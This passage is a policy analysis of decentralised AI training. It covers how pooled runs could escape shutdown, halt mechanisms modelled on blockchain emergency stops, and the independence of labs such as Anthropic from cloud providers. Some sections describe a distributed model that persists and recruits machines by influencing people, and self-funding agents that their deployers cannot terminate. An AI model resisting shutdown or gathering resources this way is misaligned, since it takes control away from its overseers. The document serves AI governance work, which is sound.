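In Long's proposed system, contributors earn tradeable shares in a model in proportion to the computing they supply. The model stays split among their machines, and nobody can assemble a usable copy for less than the cost of training a new one. Users pay to access it through the network. Long thinks payment is essential because volunteers alone would never supply enough machines. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 NVIDIA H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts, roughly 70 times less. Bitcoin machines can't train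 models, so the comparison shows only how much equipment money can attract.

A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but the model in Long's network would keep working as long as enough machines stayed online to hold all its pieces. To stop it, participants would have to give up their income by leaving at nearly the same time, and newcomers would have to refuse that income. A model good enough at influencing people could recruit more machines, and Long notes that it would not need to be self-aware to do this.

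In an emergency, a government could sabotage the run. If the network checks only a sample of the work and fines cheaters, the government could keep joining and submitting bad updates, at great expense, until training failed. Nearly perfect checking that took little compute would prevent this, and Long thinks physical disruption of communications might then be the only option left. Better security would therefore make a dangerous run harder to stop. Current checks are far from perfect. Nous calls practical verification an open problem, partly because two machines working correctly can get slightly different results from the same data.

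Long's scenario is mainly about a working model, which is harder to stop than a training run. Training needs a supply of text, regular exchanges of updates and enough machines for weeks on end, while a working model only needs enough machines to answer its users. Where every contributor holds a full copy, as in Covenant-72B, they keep the versions they already have even if the training run ends.

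### Would openness still lower the risk?

Long nevertheless concludes that decentralised training would reduce risk overall. Shared ownership would prevent a few companies from deciding, for example, what AI tutors teach children about politics. Developers would have less reason to race each other, because they would get further by pooling their computers. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model. Everyone would know the training data and methods. Nobody could privately remove a model's safeguards, because nobody could extract the weights.

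Kryś and colleagues agree with part of this. They write that cheap, collectively owned models could help protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. They add that contributors could train on private data, such as conversations or records from cars, without giving it to a central company.

The argument about power is plausible, although Long accepts that participants with more computers would have more influence. The argument about racing is weaker because it depends on pooled runs outgrowing those of any single company, and so far they are much smaller. Large companies could also bring their own data centres into the pool and take the largest shares.

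Long goes too far in claiming that openness would remove all risk of hidden behaviour being deliberately planted in models. People can know the training data without knowing what a model has learned from it, and contributors to an open network can plant hidden behaviour themselves. Nous warns that checks that are too loose would let attackers influence training subtly and consistently. The protection against stripped safeguards requires weights that nobody can extract, which rules out open releases such as Covenant-72B. Long does not discuss another advantage of unextractable weights, which is that the model would be gone if a network holding the only copy did shut down.

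Kryś and colleagues are more worried that there would be nowhere to intervene. When a company publishes a large model's weights, anyone running it at scale still needs specialised chips, usually in data centres that a government can reach. A true peer-to-peer network could train or run models with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Shared ownership does not answer this objection unless the owners also have a way to decide quickly to stop the network.

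### Has any run reached that point?

In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues found that no training protocol was fully decentralised. They distinguished algorithmic centralisation, where updates pass through a single server, from operational centralisation, where an organisation coordinates and monitors the machines. An organisation can still coordinate and monitor a network that has no central server.

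Open admission has become more common since then, but organisations still set the rules for Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B and the Teutonic-I contest. Pluralis could also have closed its run to newcomers, and the run would soon have shrunk because it had about 15 departures a day. Gensyn, another start-up, has paused its experimental products, including a training network called RL Swarm. Kryś and colleagues' observation therefore still seems to hold for large training runs in December 2026.

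Hu and Rong place the work of Prime Intellect and Nous at the "fully decentralised" end of their scale for training, a label that describes the ownership of the machines better than control over them. Their better example of decentralised control is Spore.fun, a system of AI agents that pay for their own computing, hold their own money and create new agents. The agents run inside sealed hardware, and Hu and Rong report that even the people who deployed them cannot inspect or terminate them. The agents use existing open models and do not train large new ones, so the incapacitation gap has appeared in small agents but not yet in training.

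### Four legal answers

A law could require every run to designate a person who receives orders and is responsible for what happens. This would close the accountability gap with little effort. The alternative is to pursue anonymous accounts. Courts have tried serving legal papers on unknown blockchain users by sending them a digital token, but delivery does not reveal who they are.

The designated person may have a title but no power. Hu and Rong raise this objection to the "Algorithmic Corporation", a proposed legal body that people would own and AI systems would operate. Punishing the owners would not stop agents running on other people's machines. The owners would be in a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the position of a human blamed for an automated system they barely control. A designated person should therefore have to prove, before the run starts, that they can pause it.

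Liability for those who write or deploy the protocol targets people who could have designed it differently. Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' money to hide where it came from, shows the limits of this approach. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. Hu and Rong conclude that punishment had no effect on the code. However, research they cite found that sanctions sharply reduced the program's use because intermediaries complied.

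Training depends on intermediaries far more than mixing cryptocurrency does. Ethereum's computers run Tornado Cash as part of their ordinary work, whereas Psyche's coordinator can't train anything without outside machines. If chip owners and data hosts withdrew, the coordinator's contract would remain on the blockchain indefinitely, but no training would happen until new members joined.

Rules should also treat writing software differently from deploying it. The developer of a general tool for compressing updates cannot know who will use it, and liability for every use could end valuable open research. Someone who deploys a coordinator for a particular model, however, has chosen its purpose. The best time to impose liability is when a deployer gives up the last key that could stop a large run, because this is a deliberate act by a person officials can still identify.

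Contributors could share liability too, since they supply the computing and can stop the run by leaving together. But this would be a crude way to pay for harm. If each of the 330 contributor nodes in Pluralis-8B had a different owner, an equal share of $10 million in damages would be about $30,000, in most cases for lending a consumer graphics card. A fairer rule would make contributors liable only if they continued after a public stop order. This would also reduce the incentive Long describes, in which everyone would rather keep earning while others leave, but it would do little about contributors whom nobody can identify.

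Finally, a law could forbid runs above a set size unless the operator has demonstrated a working halt procedure. This deals directly with the incapacitation gap, and officials can test the procedure before the model becomes dangerous. But a group may start without asking, or move to a more permissive country, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021. A halt also does not recover the copies of the weights that contributors already hold.

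The halt requirement is still the best starting point, because a designated person is useful only if they have the power to stop the run. Liability for deployers, and for contributors who ignore a stop order, would support that requirement. These measures assume that someone applies for permission. If no one does, officials would have to act through chip owners, hosts and payment services.

### Designing a halt

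Blockchain finance has years of experience with emergency stops, because a fault in a smart contract can let thieves take everything the contract holds. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies these mechanisms by how much they stop and who can trigger them. The table lists the paper's five levels of scope, with an example of each and a possible equivalent in a pooled run.

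| Scope | Case in blockchain finance | Equivalent in a pooled run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | BNB Chain halted in October 2022 after a $570 million exploit | Stop the blockchain that hosts the coordinator |
| Asset | Tether froze $182 million of its own tokens | Freeze the tokens that pay contributors |
| Protocol | Beanstalk shut down in April 2022 | Pause every run on the training network |
| Module | MakerDAO paused one of its exchange functions in March 2023 | Pause one run, or close it to newcomers |
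| Account | Flow isolated 1,060 addresses in December 2025 | Exclude one contributor |

The power to trigger a stop may belong to a few people with keys, to a council with a limited mandate, or to everyone through a vote. Key holders can act fastest but have the most discretion. A vote has more legitimacy but may come too late. Elem and Talmon compared 705 incidents and found that the time needed to contain an attack varied with who held this power. Narrow measures, aimed at one account or function, succeeded at least as often as broad ones and were slightly faster at the median. This favours pausing a single run over stopping a whole network.

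The losses in these incidents were very uneven, with an exponent of about 1.33. If this is the usual tail exponent, losses ten times as large were only about 21 times as rare, so a few disasters caused much of the damage. A halt procedure that has worked on many small problems may never have been tested on a disaster of this kind, so operators should rehearse a complete stop.

A small group can respond quickly to an attack, and a wider vote can then give the outcome legitimacy. After thieves attacked Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, in 2025, a small body froze $162 million. The recovery was then settled by a vote in which holders of 90.9% of the stake took part or agreed.

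A pooled run could work the same way, with a few named people able to pause it immediately and a larger body deciding whether it resumes.

The people who can pause a run also don't need any other powers. OP Labs' staff instructions, *Calling psp executor to pause*, describe such an arrangement for the Superchain, a group of connected blockchains. The Optimism Foundation signed pause orders in advance and authorised two companies, OP Labs and Coinbase, to keep them. Authorised staff at either company can use one to suspend withdrawals across the whole group without asking anyone else. The instructions open with a note that the service for sending the order still needed to be set up properly, which is a good reason for a certifier to watch a test rather than rely on a written procedure.

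Emergency powers have a drawback even when nobody uses them. Blockchain users demand intervention during a theft, but at other times they see the same power as a back door that someone could steal or abuse. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 already had functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with minor changes. Pausing a training run is less disruptive than freezing funds, because it idles machines without cutting people off from their money. It is also less effective at containment, because every downloaded copy of the weights remains usable, whereas frozen money stays in place.

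Psyche's epochs might be used to avoid Long's requirement of near-universal agreement. The coordinator could begin each new epoch only after the designated person signs a fresh approval, so the run would stop if that person disappeared. Contributors with full copies could deploy another coordinator and carry on, but whoever deployed it would be the operator of a new, unauthorised run.

A regulator's power to order a halt needs limits too. Elem and Talmon take several from constitutional law: emergency action should be a last resort, rest on powers stated in advance, go no further than necessary and aim to restore normal conditions. They also warn that temporary powers tend to last, as in Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. An emergency order to halt a run should therefore expire after a fixed period unless the regulator publishes reasons for renewing it.

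### Who writes the rules of the protocol

Hu and Rong propose building more of the law into the infrastructure. A rule written into a protocol can make a forbidden action fail, rather than punishing people after they disobey. For example, a coordinator can require a signature before each epoch. This gives considerable power to those who write the software, so Hu and Rong set four conditions for its use.

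Legitimacy requires rules to rest on an accepted authority. Token votes are a doubtful source of authority because they favour large holders and exclude everyone without tokens. A statute would be a better source for a halt rule. Contestability means that people can challenge the rules and get them changed, for example through a formal upgrade process or a clause that makes a rule expire. A coordinator whose code nobody can alter fails this condition, even if its original rules were good.

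Transparency requires clear explanations as well as open code. Hu and Rong ask for plain-language accounts of what the rules do and which compromises they contain. Psyche has public code and a public page for following its runs, but outsiders would learn more about control from a plain statement of who holds which keys. Non-domination, an idea from republican political theory, means that nobody can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others. This applies to a regulator that can halt a run without giving reasons as much as to founders and large token holders.

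These conditions can conflict. People can contest a protocol only if someone can change it, but that person could abuse the power. Removing every key that allows changes would prevent this abuse but make mistakes permanent. Hu and Rong acknowledge that no existing proposal satisfies all four conditions. For very large runs, a mistake that nobody can correct is the greater danger, so the coordinator should remain changeable, and the public register should list who can change it and what limits apply to them.

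## Independence from compute providers: what it would require

A public register can identify the operator who decides what a training run does, but that operator may still depend on the company that owns its computers. There are two reasons to limit this dependence, and a rule that addresses one may not address the other. First, a compute provider that inspects its customers for a regulator provides an independent check only if it is not also the customer. Second, a provider with enough influence over an operator can steer the operator's work or cut it off.

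### Cloud companies as inspectors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments. Airlines similarly verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people. Compute providers would help protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify some of what customers report, and deny computing to customers who break the rules.

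Providers already hold much of the information they would need. Billing records show how much hardware a customer rented and for how long, and basic data on chip activity can suggest whether a job is training a model or answering users. A provider could therefore estimate whether a run had crossed a compute threshold without reading the customer's code. But it could not tell which texts the model was learning from, or whether the operator had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues think "confidential computing", which would let customers prove such facts without revealing their data, may eventually help, but it needs more research.

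The United States had started to build part of this system. Executive Order 14110, from 2023, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The scheme is weakest when a company provides its own computing. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so the record keeper and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues say a company should not escape the rules by labelling its computing as internal. Applying the same duties to Google would produce records, but no outsider would have a reason to question them, and Google's cloud staff would be responsible for cutting off Google's researchers.

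A provider that owns part of its customer has a milder conflict of interest. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of company filings, reports that Amazon valued its holding in the AI company Anthropic at $238.7 billion. If news of a suspended training run reduced that value by 1%, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion. Amazon therefore has an incentive to stay quiet about a suspension, whether or not its shares carry votes.

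A regulator could solve the checking problem without breaking up a company. It could read the usage records directly, much as a gas company sends its own employee to read the meter, or have an unrelated firm read them.

### Where checking and control conflict

The control problem is harder because a provider can influence an operator without giving it orders, for example by delaying new capacity, raising prices or attaching conditions to the next investment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its suppliers, which are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs". These suppliers might also learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete with it.

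Heim and colleagues want providers to be able to cut off a customer that breaks the rules, but a provider could use the same power against an independent operator. A law could allow cutoffs only on a regulator's order or under a published rule, with reasons and a quick appeal. Providers could still stop supplying a customer that didn't pay, but could not interrupt a run because the model would compete with their own.

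Spreading the work over several providers makes the operator less dependent on any one of them, but each provider then sees less of the run. A dishonest developer would split a run the same way to hide it. Every provider should therefore report its part under the run number from the public register, so the regulator can add the parts together.

### Five measures of independence

The table divides independence into five parts that an inspector could check from share registers, loan agreements, supply contracts, access logs and bills, because a general promise of independence would be hard to enforce. The limits are proposals, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

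| Part | What to measure | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and votes | The provider's share of votes and, separately, its share of the operator's value, including loans that can become shares | At most 10% of votes; a provider with over 5% of the value may not verify this operator |
| Finance | How long the operator could pay its bills if the provider withdrew all funding it had offered but not yet paid | At least 12 months |
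| Contracts | The notice a provider must give before ending supply, and any exclusive rights | Notice longer than the time needed to move; no provider veto over training or release |
| Staff and board seats | Shared directors, observers, and provider employees with access to training code or weights | No shared directors or observers; a complete list of employees with access |
| Technical ability to move | The largest provider's share of training compute over 12 months, and the time taken in a rehearsed move | At most half; a successful rehearsal every year |

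A provider's ownership stake in the operator should be measured by both voting share and value, because votes affect control and value determines how much the provider would lose by reporting a problem. A provider with a large non-voting stake might have little control over the operator and still be a poor inspector.

Computing credits should count as zero in the finance test. If a cloud company buys $1 billion of an operator's shares and pays with time on its own machines, the operator can announce that it has raised $1 billion, but it has no new money to pay another provider. Cash that the operator has promised to spend with the investor should also count as zero.

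To find the largest provider's share, an inspector would add up the FLOP that each provider supplied and divide the largest amount by the total:

S = max(Cᵢ) / ΣCᵢ

where Cᵢ is the training compute from provider i. Companies in the same group count as one provider. An operator that took 60% of its training compute from one cloud company and 20% from each of two others would fail the test at S = 0.6. But a low share is no guarantee, because the other providers may have no spare machines when the largest one leaves. The operator should therefore rehearse a move by loading a recent checkpoint on another provider's computers and continuing training there.

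### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its power to demand documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on company documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025, and makes no finding of illegal conduct. Anthropic's position has since changed greatly, and the company had to describe much of it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November 2026.

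Anthropic's voting structure does well at keeping it independent of its compute providers. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and agreements limit Amazon's ownership to 12% and Google's to 14.99%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company.

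The ownership limits are weaker than they look, though. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon also holds loans to Anthropic that did not convert into shares because conversion would have taken it above 12%. Cape Fear Advisors reports the values Amazon assigned to these loans and to its shares, in total and per share. Dividing the totals by the per-share values suggests that Amazon would own about 3.5 billion shares if everything converted. Anthropic's spring 2026 funding round implied a total of roughly 16.4 billion shares, so Amazon's economic interest was probably about a fifth of the company. That is far above the suggested 5%, so Amazon should not verify Anthropic's training runs.

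These stakes are also easy to miss. Anthropic's prospectus defines its principal holders by voting shares, so the lists that normally reveal powerful investors leave out Amazon and Google. The public register would have the same gap if it covered only voting shares. Other suppliers are now shareholders too. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering.

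FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for investments that return to the investor as payments for computing. When Amazon invested its first $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. By the time of the FTC report, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. An internal document at one cloud company described its risk as limited because it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

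By 2026, Amazon had invested about $13 billion in total in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, more than eight times as much. Most of what Anthropic pays Amazon must therefore come from customers and other investors. Anthropic has become less dependent on Amazon's investment, but its contract now ties it more tightly to Amazon.

New funding still comes with conditions that favour the provider. Zinner reports that Amazon offers up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Google offers up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain agreements with other compute companies. But Anthropic could manage without either offer and should easily pass the 12-month test. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026)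 puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion in June 2026, before the public offering brought in another $91.6 billion.

Anthropic may depend on its providers for customers as well as money. According to the headline of Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*, 48% of revenue comes through cloud partners. The headline may have confused this with the cost of computing and infrastructure, which Rijo puts at 48% of second-quarter revenue. Forlini's figures confirm Rijo's percentage, with $5.6 billion of costs against $11.6 billion of revenue. Amazon and Google do resell Anthropic's models, so an inspector should ask what share of sales actually comes through them and consider what would happen if a provider removed the models from its marketplace.

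### Contracts that bind one side or both

Anthropic looks least independent in its contracts with the three large cloud companies. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the amended prospectus commits it to paying Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Google $121.3 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner, it can end these agreements only if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, although it can cancel undelivered parts of the Microsoft deal.

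Fixed payments to compute providers can discourage an operator from stopping a dangerous run, because it must keep paying for the idle machines. They also put pressure on the operator to sell more. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's long commitments with its customers' freedom to reduce their use at short notice. A regulator could require large supply contracts to suspend minimum payments during an official halt. Providers would probably charge more to cover this risk, but operators that obeyed a halt would no longer have to pay for machines they couldn't use.

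The contracts with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX, have the opposite problem. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could lose the first part of this capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May, before the capacity meant to replace it arrives.

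These contracts also show why the choice of measure matters. Google has the largest of the three minimum commitments, at 44% of their total. But SpaceXAI's monthly rate comes to about $37 billion a year, and Anthropic expects to pay all its other suppliers $45.8 billion for longer-term capacity in the year to September 2027. On that basis SpaceXAI would supply about 45% of Anthropic's computing, close to the proposed limit. Neither figure is a good substitute for the FLOP measure, because prices differ and the payments also cover answering customers' questions. A regulator would need to know how Anthropic's training compute is divided among its providers, which Anthropic does not appear to publish.

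The FTC staff also found that contract terms in at least one partnership effectively barred the developer from launching a new model on its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. This gives the cloud company some say over release, one of the powers that identify an operator. The report does not name the cloud company.

### Staff, secrets and moving costs

Cloud companies can learn a lot about their partners without a seat on the board. At least one partnership let employees spend most of their time inside the other company, and one company called these employees the "primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. One cloud company received weekly revenue figures from its partner, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The staff test therefore has to cover engineers and account managers as well as directors. Operators need help when hardware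 fails, so a blanket ban on embedded staff would be excessive, but the operator should decide what each visitor can see and record it.

Anthropic seems well prepared to move between compute providers. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, and has built software that divides jobs among them. Forlini reports that this took years of investment but reduces costs as well as dependence. Anthropic also plans its own data centres, where partners will manage the sites and lease it the computers.

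An operator that uses several compute providers may still depend on one chip designer. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buy more capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, but only part of that capacity will come from Google. The FTC staff point out that programs written for one type of chip may need rewriting for another, and that Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds at the time. An inspector should therefore calculate the largest share twice, once by provider and once by chip designer.

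### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI would have failed most of the five tests. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI's use. One person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, and Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing, data and rights to continue the work itself.

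The partnership also provides rare evidence about how long a move takes. FTC staff looked at changes to OpenAI's public code and found that the company still seemed to be moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the deal. OpenAI was a smaller company with less experience of moving, so its case is an imperfect guide. Still, SpaceXAI can leave on 90 days' notice, which would give its customer less than a fifth of that time.

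Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft then held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over new computing contracts. A week later OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

OpenAI had become freer to change compute providers, but Microsoft's financial stake in it was far above the limit suggested for an inspector. Microsoft's 27% stake did not bring the usual power over the board, because a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Whether Microsoft would exceed the 10% limit on votes depends on what else its shares allow it to veto. Any later amendment could change these results, so operators should have to file each one.

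### How the EU separated grids from power stations

Google's AI researchers and data centres belong to the same company, so there are no supply contracts to inspect, and the largest provider's share of its compute is close to 100%. An independence rule, if applied literally, would prevent Google from operating its own training runs.

European electricity companies once had a similar structure. A company that owned both power stations and the high-voltage grid could favour its own electricity, for example by connecting rival power stations slowly or not building lines that would bring in competition. Directive 2019/944, the EU's current law on the electricity market, offers three ways to prevent this.

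Under **full ownership separation**, nobody who controls a company that generates or sells electricity may also control the grid company or hold voting rights in it, and vice versa. The same person cannot sit on both boards. The European Commission has accepted small holdings that pay dividends but carry no votes or power to appoint directors. By that standard, Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic might be acceptable. But the EU electricity directive's definition of control also covers contracts that give one company decisive influence over another, so a regulator would still have to examine the loans and the supply agreement.

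With an **independent system operator**, the old company still owns the lines, but an outside body runs them, decides who may connect and plans new investment. The owner must pay for investments the regulator approves, or agree to let someone else pay.

An independent grid company can stay in the same group as the power company, but it must have its own staff, offices, computer systems and auditor. Most of its top managers cannot have worked elsewhere in the group during the previous three years, and they cannot return for four years after leaving. A compliance officer watches for favouritism. The parent company still has a say over debt and dividends, but not over daily operations. France's grid company, RTE, operates under this model, with the power company EDF as its main shareholder.

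The two weaker models are available only where an integrated company owned the grid in September 2009. Under all three models, a national regulator must certify the grid company after receiving an opinion from the European Commission, and must review the certificate if the company's circumstances change.

### What would carry over to AI

Separating staff is the measure that would transfer best to cloud companies. A company could place the employees who measure large training runs in a unit with its own management and computer systems, and let the regulator approve the unit's head. This would solve much of the checking problem, because those employees would no longer report to the people using the machines. An independent system operator for data centres would separate the two groups even more thoroughly, but it would also have to decide, for example, which Google project gets scarce chips,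 and few outsiders could do that well.

Solving the control problem would require a barrier around the AI laboratory rather than the data centres. In electricity, the grid needs protection from its parent company because every power station depends on it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing infrastructure, but the independence requirement protects the operator, which is a customer of that infrastructure. Copying the electricity directive without moving the barrier would give the data centres an independent board and leave the laboratory under Google's full control.

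A separate board for Google's AI laboratory could stop the parent from overruling a safety decision for commercial reasons, but it could not make the laboratory independent under the five tests, because Google would still own it and pay for everything. A company like this should either sell the laboratory or the computing business, or receive a certificate that openly describes it as integrated, with outside verification to make up for the missing independence. The certificate is more realistic, because a forced sale would be a huge intervention and the evidence so far does not show that integrated companies run less safe training than companies that rent their computing power.

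The electricity rules' broad definition of control would also cover an exclusive contract that a simple ownership limit would miss. Regulators should count the activities of a company's whole group. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany partly because its law ignored a group's activities outside the EU. Countries may exempt owners of local networks with fewer than 100,000 customers from some of the separation rules, which is a precedent for exempting small training runs.

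As an exception, the directive can treat two public bodies as separate even when the same state owns both. Sweden, for instance, owns both its national grid and the power company Vattenfall. If AI rules followed this example, a ministry could train a model on another ministry's computers and still count as independent. That might be enough for the meter readings, but it would offer little protection against a government that wants to control the model.

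The economic argument for the directive is much weaker in AI. A region normally has one high-voltage grid, and building another would be wasteful, but Anthropic buys computing from at least four large companies that compete with one another. Regulated charges also give a separate grid company a steady income, whereas nobody guarantees that an AI operator will earn enough to replace its chips every few years. Unlike a grid, an AI operator could also move abroad to avoid the rules.

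### Lost efficiency

Companies that design chips and models together can make both work better. According to the FTC staff, a participant in one partnership estimated that joint chip design had given the cloud company more performance for its money. AI developers also received discounts, sometimes much larger than those advertised. Strictly separating developers from compute providers could eliminate some of these gains.

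The five tests would allow most of this cooperation, since a cloud company can design a chip with a customer without owning it or sharing a director. The main drawback would come from the limit on the largest provider's share. An operator that had to split every run among several clouds might need low-communication training, which reduces quality. The limit should therefore apply to an operator's total training over 12 months, so that the operator could train one model entirely with Amazon and the next with Google.

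A small operator that does only one large run a year could meet the requirement with a single provider by showing a successful rehearsal and a long notice period. This is less safe than using two providers, but requiring every operator to have two would penalize the companies least able to negotiate with several cloud providers at once.

### Who else can pay?

The objection about money was strong when the FTC staff wrote their report. They found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding and computing for the two developers they studied. A ban on such investments in 2023 might well have left Anthropic and OpenAI too small to compete with Google, and so reduced the number of independent operators.

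Anthropic's listing shows that the largest companies now have alternatives. The public offering and the sale to suppliers together raised $119.5 billion, 22% of it from suppliers. But Anthropic reached that point with years of help from Amazon and Google, and public investors may have bought its shares partly because it already had enough computing power. The listing is therefore poor evidence that a new company could do the same.

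A transitional rule would fit this history better than a ban. A provider could fund a young operator heavily as long as its shares carried few votes, the operator could spend the money anywhere, and the provider gave up any role in verifying the run. The remaining limits would apply once the operator's runs passed a compute threshold. Providers with existing investments would need several years to adjust, since forcing Amazon to sell its Anthropic holding, worth over $200 billion, all at once would also hurt Anthropic's other shareholders.

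### When contributors also govern

In some pooled runs, the compute providers are meant to govern. In Long's proposed network, they would own the model through the shares they earn, so they would control the operator by design. A simple ban on control by providers would outlaw this arrangement, even though no single company would dominate it.

A dairy cooperative has the same structure, since the farmers who supply the milk also own the dairy. This becomes a problem when one farmer can dictate to the others, so the vote limit should apply to each contributor and its affiliates combined, and to any group that has agreed to vote together. If votes in Covenant-72B had been proportional to the computing contributed, the average participant in a round would have had about 6%, below the suggested limit of 10%. Any nine average participants could still have formed a majority. The limit also works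 only if the operator knows who its largest contributors are.

A network that recruits a run's contributors, as Bittensor did for Covenant AI, can also have power over the run. The network itself counts as a compute provider, so every contributor could be within the vote limit and the run could still fail the test of technical ability to move. To pass that test, the operator would have to show that it could bring together enough machines without the network.

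Even a well-balanced group of contributors is poorly placed to inspect a training run, because each sees only part of it and all gain if the model succeeds. If the network pays them for each round, they also lose income whenever training stops. An emergency pause should therefore not depend on their votes, and a certifier with no stake in the model should do the verification.

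## Accountability to those who contribute compute: votes, tokens and exit

Contributors should not control an emergency pause, but they could hold an operator to account for slower decisions, such as extending a run, dividing the income or choosing a licence. They can vote, if the project's rules allow it, or leave, taking their machines and perhaps a copy of the model.

### One member, one vote

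The simplest rule gives each contributor one vote, however many machines it lends. Cooperatives usually work this way. The Inference Cooperative, which gives its members access to AI models, charges dues on a sliding scale starting at $5 a month, but every member gets the same monthly credit and a seat in governance. The members decide together on prices and which models to offer.

The cooperative runs existing models and does not train its own, partly for financial reasons. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, co-founder Schneider (2026) explains that the cost of answering queries rises with use, so a cooperative can start without much capital. A training run needs nearly all its computing before there is a finished model to use or sell. Members of a cooperative that trained its own model would have to risk far more money, and those who risked the most would probably want more than one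 vote.

In a pooled run, the operator would also have to know who its members are. If accounts are easy to create, a firm can register 50 machines as 50 voters. Covenant AI, for example, could count only registered identities. A certifier could check members' identities in private, but contributors who insisted on anonymity would lose their votes.

One member, one vote works best for decisions that affect all members in much the same way, such as electing a board or changing the licence. It works less well for dividing income, because many small contributors could vote themselves most of what a few large ones had earned.

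### Votes weighted by computing power or tokens

A project can instead give contributors one vote per chip. Opening extra accounts then brings no extra votes, and whoever supplies most of the chips has most of the votes.

Suppose a run uses 1,000 identical chips. Three firms lend 200 each, and 100 individuals lend four each. The individuals want to delay the model's release for more safety tests, while the firms want to release it now. The firms win 600 to 400 if the project counts one vote per chip, but lose 100 to 3 if it counts one vote per contributor.

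| Voting rule | Three firms | 100 individuals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote | 3% | 97% | Delay |
| One account, one vote, after the firms split into accounts of four chips | 60% | 40% | Release |
| One vote per chip | 60% | 40% | Release |
| One vote per token, after the individuals sell half their tokens to the firms | 80% | 20% | Release |
| One vote per chip, with each firm limited to 10% of all votes | 30% | 70% | Delay |

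If the network pays tokens in proportion to computing, they initially record work. But contributors may need to sell their tokens to cover electricity bills, and investors who have never lent a machine can buy them, so over time a token vote measures wealth more than contribution. The last row applies the limit proposed earlier for compute providers. This protects the individuals only if somebody checks that the firms have not split into smaller accounts.

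Low turnout makes the imbalance worse. If only 30 of the individuals voted, the firms' share under one vote per chip would rise from 60% to 83%. In Bittensor, most holders of the network's token, TAO, don't commit it to its individual projects. FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, whose author has a business interest in these projects, estimates that holders had committed only about 20% of TAO in circulation to them.

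Software can carry out the results of some votes automatically, for example by changing how it divides payments. A vote on training data or release is only advisory unless the operator has agreed in a contract to follow the result, or the voters control the accounts that publish the model.

### Delegated councils

Most contributors have no time to study every proposal, so a project can let them choose delegates. Bittensor tried this with its Senate. Holders of its token, TAO, could commit, or "stake", their tokens to a delegate who would vote for them. According to the Bittensor documentation of March 2025, the Senate had twelve seats, and each member needed more than 2% of all staked tokens, counting those staked by supporters. Once the Senate was full, a newcomer with more stake than the lowest-staked member took that member's seat.

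If each chip in the example came with one staked token, any of the three firms could win a seat alone. Each individual would have 0.4% of the stake, so six of them would have to agree on a delegate to win a seat.

The Senate also had limited powers, since its delegates could reject changes but not propose them. According to the December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance*, proposals came from the Triumvirate, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network. A proposal took effect only after a majority of the Senate approved it and a Triumvirate member then closed the vote.

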